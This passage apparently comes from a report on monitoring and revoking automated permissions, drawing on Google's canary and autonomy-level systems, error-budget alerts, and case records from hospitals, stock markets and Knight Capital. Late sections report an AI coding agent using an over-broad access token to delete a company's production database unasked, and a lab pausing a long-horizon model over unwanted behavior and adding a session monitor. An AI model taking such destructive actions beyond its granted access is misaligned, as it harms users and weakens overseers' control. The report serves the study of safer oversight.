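Azevedo suggests estimating the drift rate from recent performance. This works only if performance is measured before humans correct the agent's work. If reviewers catch 70% of an agent's errors, a one-point drop in the agent's own accuracy lowers the corrected accuracy by only 0.3 points. An operator who used the corrected figures would underestimate the drift rate by 70% and, for the same buffer, wait more than three times too long before renewal.

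For frequent actions, comparing results over several weeks can give a fairly precise estimate of drift, and is much more informative than comparing one day with the next. If engineers audit 96 restarts a day for eight weeks and find 0.5% of them bad in each half, they can rule out an average rise of more than about 0.01 percentage points a day at 95% confidence. But this limits only the average drift over those eight weeks, and doesn't rule out sudden changes in risk, such as those a database upgrade can cause within a minute.

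A lapsing license reacts slowly to such a change. Suppose the engineers audit 96 restarts a day, use the past 21 days, and need a day for each verdict. If the share of bad restarts jumps from 0.5% to 10%, the audits would take about 45 hours to push the total past the 2% limit, and the agent would make about 90 bad restarts in that time. So the operator still needs an alarm for sudden changes. The expiry date protects against changes that the alarm misses. An alarm too weak to justify demotion can still prompt an early renewal.

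## What operators of deployed systems report

Some large companies run software that withdraws an automatic permission or stops a release when metrics deteriorate. These systems handle far more real changes than any of the experiments described so far. But almost all the figures come from the companies themselves, which chose what to measure and publish.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy for AI agents that deal with incidents in Google's production systems.

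| Level | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitors at most | Investigate, decide and act |
| L1 | Also investigates and suggests causes | Decide and act |
| L2 | Also prepares an action and carries it out after approval | Approve or refuse each action |
| L3 | Also approves its own actions in specific, well-defined situations | Handle new or complex incidents |
| L4 | Also plans and adapts a series of actions until the incident is over | Have no required role |

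An L3 permission is a license, and moving from L3 to L2 is a demotion. Google's AI Operator agent works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations.

An agent starts at L2. It reaches L3 for a bounded type of incident only after a sustained, statistically significant success rate on incidents for which people have verified the right response. A proposal to roll back a program counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version. Google repeats these evaluations every night on recent incidents, but it does not publish the success rate it requires.

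The evaluations measure agreement with engineers, not whether an action helped. The verified answers come partly from software. When an incident ends, it suggests a description of what the engineer did, which the engineer accepts, changes or rejects. A tired engineer may accept a slightly wrong description, and the agent would then have to match the mistake to be marked correct.

Agents send each request to a separate control layer instead of changing production directly. The layer does a dry run of the action, checks that it relates to an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions already under way. If it detects an elevated risk score or an anomaly in production, it turns the L3 request into an L2 request and asks an engineer to approve it.

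This downgrade is narrower than the demotions in the simulated rules because it applies to only one request. The agent keeps its L3 permission and its next request gets a new check, so nobody has to reinstate it and there is less need for hysteresis. However, an agent whose judgment has deteriorated while production looks normal can keep acting alone until an evaluation or an engineer catches the problem.

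The definition of "anomalous" also matters, because the agent acts only during open incidents, when something is already wrong. If every anomaly caused a downgrade, the agent would almost never act at L3. In an outage with 100 restart requests an hour, the engineer on call would have to decide on one every 36 seconds.

Google has "Red Button" controls for the worst outages. Engineers can use them to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permissions across the whole fleet. The control layer can downgrade a request automatically, but a person decides whether to revoke permissions fleet-wide.

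Google cautions that anomalies often have no effect on users. One of its responses is Detectr, which groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media to find outages that ordinary metrics have missed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Detectr was the main source of escalation for many outages and reduced their impact on customers by hundreds of hours in total. Complaints are more direct evidence of harm than an unusual metric, but they arrive only after users have noticed the harm.

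The time savings Google has published are for tools that help people investigate incidents. In an A/B test, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about an incident's cause reduced the mean time to mitigation by 10%. Dashboards that automatically gather evidence reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they support, though Google describes no control group for that figure. Neither result shows whether downgrades prevent harm.

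Estimating that would require published figures from Google on how often downgrades happen, how often engineers then refuse the action, and how long they take to decide. With the losses assumed earlier for restarts, asking an engineer is worthwhile only if more than 20% of the downgraded restarts would have gone wrong. If engineers approved 99 out of 100 without changes, the downgrade would mostly add delay.

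### Canary releases and automatic rollback

A *canary release* sends a small share of traffic to a new version of a program, while a *control group* stays on the old version. Software compares the two groups' metrics while both run. If the canary does worse, the release stops, and software can *roll back* the canary by returning it to the old version.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests. If that version receives 5% of traffic, the service fails 1% of its requests instead of 20%. Google reports that new program versions and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents, so a check at release covers the most common cause.

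A control group can reveal changes that are far too small for a forecast band to detect. Suppose a new version of the server software handles 5% of the million hourly requests in the restart example, and its failure rate rises from 1.00% to 1.20%. The overall failure rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.01%, an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation. A busy customer or a slow database usually affects both groups, so subtracting one group's failure rate from the other's cancels most of the ordinary variation. If only the randomness of individual failures remains, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.046 percentage points after an hour, and the rise of 0.20 points is more than four standard deviations.

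The comparison still has to be representative. Google warns that a canary run at a quiet time of day is unlikely to reveal faults that appear only under heavy load. It recommends perhaps a dozen metrics at most, chosen for how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Processor use, for example, can change without affecting users, so a check based on it may stop so many good releases that engineers disable the check.

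*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes CAS, the shared system Google built for these comparisons. At the time, CAS evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. A separate release tool sets up the canary, requests a verdict from CAS, and then continues the release, rolls it back or alerts a person. In practice, CAS needs at least five minutes of data.

CAS fails a release if any check fails. If a dozen independent checks each failed 5% of harmless releases, 46% of harmless releases would fail at least one. CAS therefore learns which checks a program usually fails and ignores those failures.

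This learning can also make CAS ignore a real fault. Suppose a check has passed 20 times, and CAS predicts a pass only while more than 90% of past results are passes. If an engineer tries a dangerous release three times and the check fails each time, only 20 of 23 results (87%) are passes. CAS then predicts a failure on the fourth try and ignores it when it happens. The real system gives more weight to recent and similar results, so the number of tries would differ. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that repeated retries can make dangerous behavior the new norm. An operator who keeps trying to reinstate a license could likewise train its monitor to ignore a fault, so failed attempts should not become part of the baseline.

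Two other features of CAS would be risky in a license monitor. If CAS has no history for a check, it uses the most generous settings, but a newly licensed action probably needs the strictest. CAS can also return no verdict when its own infrastructure is unavailable. A license should specify what happens then, because a monitor that isn't working can't warn that the action has become unsafe.

### Sequential tests for canaries

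Engineers want to stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so they check the results repeatedly. This makes ordinary statistical tests raise too many false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix instead uses sequential tests, which remain valid however often engineers check.

Lindon and Malek provide sequential tests for errors and other events that software counts, and these tests stay valid when the underlying rates change over time. If the canary and control groups are the same size and both versions are equally good, each new error has a 50% chance of coming from the canary, even when evening traffic doubles the number of errors in both groups.

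Suppose the canary and control each receive 5% of the million hourly requests, and the new version doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Two-thirds of the errors then come from the canary. A bettor who expected exactly this change could multiply their money by 4/3 after each canary error and by 2/3 after each control error. Raising an alarm when one dollar has grown to 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. The bettor reaches 20 dollars after about 53 errors, which takes about two minutes at 1,500 errors an hour.

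This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If one broken device in the canary group retries the same request 50 times in a minute, the test could raise a false alarm. Counting each device at most once would prevent this.

Randomly assigning whole devices, instead of single requests, also lets operators use what they know about each device. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) applies this to a canary test at a video-streaming service, where each device had an equal chance of getting either version. The method uses regression to remove the part of each result that other information about the device can predict. With less random variation left, the test reached a conclusion sooner.

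### How much harm canaries prevent

Davidovič and Beyer report that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal review, though outages that did not happen are difficult to measure. They also report that teams without CAS have noticeably more of these reviews, but teams that adopt canaries may be more careful in other ways too.

The CAS team considered ignoring a random subset of failed verdicts to see what damage followed. They decided not to rely on this because so many other factors affect the size of an outage that they did not expect a clear result. Instead, they looked for major outages that an additional CAS feature could have prevented, and used the losses to estimate that feature's value. This helps them decide what to build next, but it doesn't account for the harm of stopping good releases.

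Other companies' figures are also self-reported and have the same limits. Chamley, a solutions architect at Google Cloud, cites an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases and over 95% of those for critical services. These percentages don't measure how much harm canaries prevent.

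Stopping a canary also does less harm than stopping most licensed actions. If CAS stops a canary by mistake, the old version keeps running and users wait longer for the new one. If a monitor suspends restarts by mistake, failed processes stay down until an engineer reaches them. Evidence that rollbacks are worthwhile therefore may not apply to suspensions.

### When there is no control group

An operator can use a canary when the agent itself changes. For example, a new model could handle 5% of restarts while the old one handles the rest. But if the supplier replaces the model for all its customers at once, the operator may have no old version to compare it with.

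Comparing a canary group with a control group can miss changes in the environment that affect both. If a database upgrade makes restarts dangerous on every server, the two groups deteriorate together and the difference between them stays near zero. Google therefore recommends checking absolute service targets as well as the difference between groups.

The operator could instead compare servers that the agent restarts with servers that engineers restart by hand. In principle, this measures the effect of the license directly. However, when the agent restarts a server, the load balancer sends that server's traffic to the others, including those that engineers restart. If the extra traffic causes failures there, the comparison underestimates the harm.

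Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* points out that a change in one service can also break another that depends on it. A canary that monitors only the changed service would miss this. CAS can detect such failures by also comparing the back-end servers that receive traffic from the canary with those that receive traffic from the control group.

Without a control group, operators can only compare a metric with its own past values. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in a metric. After a Monday release, for example, the software might compare working-day traffic with weekend traffic. A forecast band corrects for known daily and weekly cycles, but not for a new event such as a product launch.

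Monitoring a metric over time can still be useful when the metric measures the loss directly. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Meta has used for seven years to find small performance losses in running software. The paper reports that the losses caught each year would otherwise have wasted millions of servers. Wasted computing capacity is the harm that FBDetect is used to detect, whereas a rise in failed requests is only indirect evidence that restarts have become unsafe.

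### Error budgets and burn rates

A *service level objective* (SLO) is a target for how reliable a service should be, such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the *error budget*. Unlike a forecast band, an alert based on this budget measures harm to users against an agreed limit, whether or not the level of errors is usual.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* compares alert rules by precision, recall, detection time and reset time. Precision and recall refer to significant events, which use a large part of the error budget. Reset time is how long an alert continues after the problem ends.

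The simplest rule raises an alert whenever the error rate over the past ten minutes reaches 0.1%. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but its precision is low. The errors that trigger an alert may use only 0.02% of the monthly error budget, so an operator could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the target.

Averaging over 36 hours improves precision, and the rule still detects a total outage in just over two minutes. But the alert continues for about 36 hours after the outage ends. Requiring errors to persist for an hour is worse, because a total outage would use 140% of the monthly error budget before the alert, and a service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never trigger it.

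Google uses the *burn rate*, which is the current error rate divided by the rate that would use up the error budget in exactly 30 days. With a 99.9% target, a burn rate of 14.4 means 1.44% of requests fail. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so an hour at this rate uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget.

Each of Google's recommended alerts fires only when the burn rate is high over both a long and a short window. The long window ensures the problem is large enough to matter, and the short one ends the alert soon after the errors stop. A *page* interrupts an engineer immediately, while a *ticket* can wait until the next working day. The last column applies the same burn rates to a license that allows 2% of restarts to be bad.

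| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used | Response | Share of restarts that must be bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page | 28.8% |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page | 12% |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket | 6% |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket | 2% |

A total outage triggers the one-hour page after about 52 seconds, and the page stops about five minutes after the outage ends. The longer windows catch slower losses. With only a one-hour rule at a burn rate of 36, a service could use its error budget at 35 times the budgeted rate without triggering an alert, and exhaust the monthly budget in 20.5 hours.

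Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* uses Google's ratio of short to long windows, and its table for a 99.9% target also gives a burn rate of 14.4 over one hour. Commercial products have therefore adopted Google's starting values, but this doesn't show how precise the alerts are. Google's own figures were calculated, not measured in its services.

Burn-rate alerts on failed requests would protect users against a large outage but would be a poor monitor for the restart license. Suppose the service's target allows 1.5% of requests to fail, and 1.00% normally do. If all 20 restarts each hour go bad and each loses 500 requests, the share of failures rises to about 2.00%. That is a burn rate of 1.33, which would trigger only the three-day rule. That rule would open a ticket after about 36 hours, by which time the agent would have carried out 720 bad restarts.

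The operator can apply burn rates to the outcomes of restarts instead, but must then adjust the windows. If the share of bad restarts rises from 1% to 10%, the burn rate is 5, which is below both paging thresholds. The three-day rule would open a ticket after about eight hours, when the three-day average passes 2%, unless a chance run of bad restarts triggered a page first. The sequential rule described earlier for the 2% limit needs about five and a half hours to detect the rise.

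The short windows also contain too few restarts. At 20 an hour, a five-minute window averages fewer than two, so a single bad restart can push it far over its threshold. Google describes the same problem for a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target. One failed request is a burn rate of 1,000 and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget, so it triggers a page immediately.

Google suggests generating artificial requests or combining several small services. For restarts, engineers could have the agent restart spare processes as a test. But if the fault affects only real processes, the successful tests would make the error rate look lower than it is. Combining services can also hide the complete failure of one.

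### Advice and products for AI agents

Cloud providers now recommend similar monitoring for AI agents. AWS recommends handling anomalies according to their type. Slow responses or errors should trigger an automated investigation, changes in the agent's behavior should go to a person for review, and anything relevant to security should be escalated immediately. AWS warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads teams to ignore real problems.

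This advice is compatible with Google's warning, because a change in an agent's behavior leads to a review, not directly to a demotion. AWS also advises operators to show anomalies alongside recent releases to help identify the cause. But AWS does not publish how many anomalies each route receives or how many turn out to be harmful.

Some products also stop the agent. Optimizely's *Configure Execution Guardrails* describes a feature that learns an agent's normal behavior from its first 20 successful runs. Over the next 30 runs, it flags unusual ones without blocking them. After that, it stops runs that deviate extremely from the baseline. Automatic stopping is on by default, at the most lenient of five sensitivity settings.

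Fifty runs are a small sample. Even if conditions never changed, a band wide enough to include all 50 would exclude about one new run in 51 on average. The restart agent would complete 50 runs in two and a half hours, so its baseline could come entirely from a quiet Sunday morning. Optimizely does not publish an error rate for its method, which may use a wider margin.

The baseline also describes what is usual, which may not be safe. Optimizely evaluates the quality of an agent's output separately, and notes that the guardrails sometimes flag a run that passes the quality evaluation and sometimes don't flag one that fails it. People can remove a bad run from the baseline, but only if they notice it. A new version of an agent inherits the old version's baseline, which helps detect changes between versions but can make an improvement look abnormal.

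When an operator changes the sensitivity, the software re-evaluates past runs and shows how many each setting would have flagged, a feature that would be useful in any license monitor. If engineers have checked the outcomes of some of those runs, they can also estimate false alarms and missed failures before letting the monitor stop anything.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes a written authorization for each deployment. It names the people responsible, the limits on what the agent may do, the evidence required and how often someone has to renew the authorization. Several agents may share one model, so a fault in that model could affect all of them even if each has its own authorization. The proposal draws on workshops and interviews, not on a comparison of organizations with and without such authorizations.

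### False alarms in service

Companies publish few figures on how often their alarms are false. *A Real-Time Framework for Detecting Efficiency Regressions in a Globally Distributed Codebase* explains why Facebook needed high precision when it tested more than 1,000 code changes a day. If 1% of harmless changes raised an alarm, engineers would have to investigate about ten false alarms a day.

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives unusually specific results for a system that monitors releases in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. For updates to the software that manages the cloud, the paper reports a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8%, so about one alarm in 20 was false and the system missed about one bad release in 500. These figures are self-reported, and recall counts only the bad releases that someone eventually identified.

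Such high precision would be hard to reproduce in a license monitor, even with an equally good detector. If 20 of every 1,000 releases are bad, Gandalf's figures imply about one false alarm for every 900 harmless releases. A license monitor with the same false alarm rate per hourly reading would raise almost ten false alarms a year. With one harmful change a year, only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

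A release monitor checks for harm just after a known change, when harm is relatively likely, whereas a license monitor also has to run for thousands of hours in which nothing relevant has changed. The operator can make the license monitor more sensitive after a recorded change, such as a model update or a database upgrade, and require stronger evidence at other times. Unrecorded changes would then take longer to detect.

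False alarms also affect how people respond to real ones. Davidovič and Beyer report cases in which Google engineers ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. They attribute many of these cases to mistrust of complex automation, so they had CAS explain its verdicts in plain language and with graphs. Automatic demotion prevents an engineer from ignoring an alarm, but an engineer who no longer trusts the monitor can still raise its threshold, switch it off or approve every restart without reviewing it.

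## Records and case reports from hospitals, markets and automated systems

Operators' own reports seldom describe permissions that stayed in force too long, but some of these failures are documented in public records, including medical papers, a regulator's order and a supplier's account of its own mistake. These records describe how people ended the permissions and how much harm occurred before then.

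### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

The Epic Sepsis Model, built by the hospital-software company Epic Systems, scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts clinicians when the score is high enough. The alerts go out without human approval, but clinicians decide on treatment. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

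In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the weeks on the first COVID-19 case.

| Week starting (days after first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
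| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

Compared with three weeks before the first case, alerts three weeks after it were up 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

A three-deviation band fitted to the eight weeks before the first case has an upper limit of about 10.3% for the share of patients and 1,047 for the number of alerts. The share exceeds its limit in the week starting on day 7, so a weekly monitor would have raised an alarm after two weeks. The number of alerts stays just under its limit until the week starting on day 21, so its alarm would have come after four weeks, later than Michigan's decision.

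However, the earlier alarm would have been misleading. In the week that triggered it, the hospitals sent slightly fewer alerts than usual, and the share rose only because wards were emptying. A single hospital's figures would also vary more than these totals.

Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, and neither metric measures it. They point out that canceled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. If none of the patients who left would have set off an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have a different cause, such as more sepsis, or other severe illness that the model mistook for sepsis.

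A model's alert rate can rise because the condition it detects has become more common or because it is raising more false alerts, and these two causes have opposite implications. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports sepsis in 3.3% of 31,951 hospitalizations. The model flagged 62% of those cases and 12.4% of the others, which is 14% of all hospitalizations, and about one in seven alerts was correct. Suppose the share flagged rises to 21%. If sepsis has become more common and the model works as before, about half of its alerts are now correct. If sepsis is no more common and the model is raising more false alerts, only about one in ten is correct.

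Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give a more definite account of Michigan's decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the hospital's AI committee deactivated the model because its alerts were spurious. One of them chairs that committee, so their letter is good evidence of why it acted, but weaker evidence that accuracy fell because it contains no measurement. Karandeep Singh of Michigan is an author of both this letter and the later publication by Wong and colleagues, which leaves the cause open.

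The model had performed poorly even before the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan data from 2018 and 2019, and rarely found a case that staff had not already flagged. The article links these results to the pandemic, but the data predate it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research in which a widely used sepsis model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

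The share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the eight weeks before the first case, so a drift monitor would not have flagged a problem, even though the model perhaps should never have had a license.

The extra alerts came to about 17 a day per hospital. Neither publication records what harm they did, or whether any patient suffered after Michigan switched the model off. But a model prevents little harm if it rarely finds a case before the staff do, so switching it off probably did little harm, even if the suspension was unnecessary. The decision was therefore reasonable even without proof that accuracy had fallen.

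### Price bands on US stocks

US stock exchanges run bands on thousands of securities at once. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, approved halts for single stocks after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. It approved their replacement, the limit-up limit-down rule, on May 31, 2012, as the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* records. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain how the rule worked in 2015:

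1. A security's opening price becomes its reference price.
2. The average trade price over the past five minutes replaces the reference price whenever the two differ by at least 1%.
3. Large stocks and heavily traded funds may trade only within 5% of the reference price. For most other securities, the limit is 10%. Both bands are twice as wide from 9:30 to 9:45 a.m. and after 3:35 p.m.
4. If the best bid stays at the upper limit, or the best offer at the lower limit, for more than 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that security for at least five minutes.

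The rule therefore restricts trading first, by forbidding trades outside the band, and suspends it only if the pressure lasts.

Because the reference price moves, the rule catches only fast changes. If a price falls steadily by 1% a minute, the five-minute average is about 2.5% above the current price, and the delay in updating the reference price can add another percentage point. The price stays within a 5% band, but after half an hour it has fallen by 26%.

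On August 24, 2015, many of these bands triggered pauses at almost the same time. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, was more than 5% below its previous close before the market opened, according to the SEC staff's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The note's summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* adds that SPY was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

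InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day. The SEC counted 1,058 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks, and 220 in other securities. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

Ordinary variation can hardly explain these halts. In Gerig and Murphy's sample of 926 funds, daily returns had an average standard deviation of 1.1%, so a 10% move within minutes was about nine times as large as a typical daily one. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports SEC Chair Mary Jo White's statement that some products appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings. Anyone who sold at those prices would have received much less than the holdings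 were worth.

Gerig and Murphy found that both a surge in trading and a shortage of standing orders contributed to the pauses, which affected 231 of their 926 funds. The quarter of funds with the largest surge in trading were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter that normally followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely. The alarms thus had a common cause, unlike the independent false alarms assumed in the earlier calculations for 100 metrics. An operator who receives dozens of alarms in one hour should look for a shared cause before reviewing each license separately.

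One safeguard may also have triggered others. The New York Stock Exchange opens partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 that morning it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. InvestmentNews reports that fund prices fell rapidly because stocks the funds held weren't trading, and that this triggered the halts. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq stocks opened on time.

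The late openings also weakened the market-wide alarm. If the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. The index used the previous trading day's closing price for each NYSE-listed stock that had not yet opened on the exchange, so it fell by only 5.2% and trading continued. A license monitor that replaces missing readings with old ones could fail in the same way during an outage. Counting the individual bands that have triggered could provide a second alarm that does not depend on the index.

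InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports a complaint that the fixed five-minute trading halts were sometimes too short for markets to stabilize, so exchanges quickly halted some securities again. ICI, an association of fund companies, notes that some halts came within a minute of trading opening or resuming. Hysteresis is meant to prevent this rapid switching between halting and resuming.

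The narrower bands after 9:45 could also slow a recovery. A fund that fell through two 10% bands before 9:45 would be at 81% of its original price, and with 5% bands it would need five steps to get back.

The exchanges later changed the rule for securities with no trade in their opening auction. The first reference price for these securities had been the midpoint between the opening bid and offer. Global X, a fund company, notes that this could distort the bands. The revised rule uses the previous session's closing price. The exchanges also removed periods in which securities could trade without bands, and standardized how trading resumes after a halt. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that differences in how exchanges responded had made the day's problems worse.

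### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on trades it made in 45 minutes, although an internal system had begun sending warnings before the market opened. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router automatically split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, Power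 Peg started again and kept sending orders without a limit. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and no software revoked the router's permission in response.

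The usefulness of the emails depends partly on how many similar ones arrived on harmless days, which the SEC does not report. But the potential loss was so large that even a poor signal could have justified a stop. Suppose a needless one-hour shutdown would have cost Knight $1 million. Stopping the router before the market opened would then have been worthwhile if the chance of such a failure was above about 0.2%, by the rule *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). Even if similar emails had arrived on all 250 trading days of a year and only one day had led to this loss, the chance would have been 0.4%. Reading the emails would have cost far less than a shutdown.

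A fixed limit could also have stopped the losses without any forecast. The account where unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. Knight could also have compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it.

Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but their monitoring tool was slow in heavy trading and did not display the limits or send alerts about the firm's exposure. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. Google, by contrast, has controls for fleet-wide revocation.

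One attempted repair increased the damage because engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg there too. Returning to the previous version is usually a safe response to a faulty release, but here the previous version contained the fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever their cause.

Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). It had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

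### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* describes the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, and says it was working on a task in a staging environment, which is meant for testing. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, says the deletion took a single request and nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the same time, but it is a machine-written summary and does not independently confirm it.

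Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of how an agent deleted a database hosted by the company, though nobody had told it to. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it much broader permission than its task required. The token worked for everything in the user's Railway account, so Railway's software accepted the request to delete the database.

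Users who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. This risk had come up before in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum in which a customer asks for help recovering data deleted on April 13. A Railway employee replies that deletions requested by a program have no grace period.

Computing reports that the PocketOS deletion caused a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms that Railway later recovered the data, which early accounts had described as lost. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs and deletions of backups. This change made the permission safer for all Railway's customers without Railway having to detect drift.

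### OpenAI's pause and restored access

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use, staff had observed unwanted behavior that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI acted in response to these incidents rather than to a metric moving outside its expected range.

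OpenAI built new evaluations from these incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to examine it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more unwanted actions than had been caught before. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity, then restored limited access under continued monitoring.

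The replays are stronger evidence that the safeguards work on known failures than that new failures are rare. The model did not necessarily attempt the same unwanted action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed, but without the number of sessions, outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. OpenAI says it is adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but does not publish how often they occur.

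### Missing comparison groups

Most of these cases became public because something had gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often monitoring succeeds. The SEC mentions in a footnote that Knight had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it does not report how often this control prevented a loss or interrupted normal trading. An operator would need both figures to decide whether to adopt such a control.

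Case reports also lack a comparison group to show what happens under similar conditions without the withdrawal. Michigan switched its model off, and Wong and colleagues had data from three other health systems, but they compared numbers of alerts, not patients' outcomes. Comparing sepsis deaths could have given some evidence about the effect of the decision, though the hospitals also differed in other ways.

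The market data include 695 funds that did not pause, but Gerig and Murphy used them to explain why other funds paused and did not test whether pausing helped. To test that, researchers could compare funds whose quotes stayed at the edge of the band for slightly less than 15 seconds with funds whose quotes stayed there slightly longer. The two groups would have been in similar conditions, but only the second would have paused.

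### Speed of harm and detection delay

Even without a comparison group, the timings in these cases can help an operator decide how fast a monitor has to be. The harm done before a permission ends is roughly

harm per minute × (minutes until the alarm + minutes until the action stops)

Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. The table uses this average to estimate what Knight would have lost under each of four hypothetical monitors, although the true rate may have varied.

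| Monitor and response | Delay | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every second, stops automatically after three bad readings | 3 seconds | $0.5 million |
| Reads every minute, stops automatically after three bad readings | 3 minutes | $31 million |
| Reads every minute, and an engineer takes five more minutes to stop the router | 8 minutes | $82 million |
| Reads every hour, stops automatically after three bad readings | 3 hours | The full $460 million |

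A more sensitive detection rule would hardly have helped Knight, because the change was so large that almost any rule would have detected it on the first reading. The loss depended on how often software checked the positions and how quickly a person or an automated system acted.

The choice of rule matters more for smaller changes. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) described earlier takes about ten hourly readings to detect a rise of one standard deviation. With readings every minute, it could in principle take ten minutes, but faster readings do not always shorten the delay in proportion, because neighboring readings would probably be correlated and each one might be noisier.

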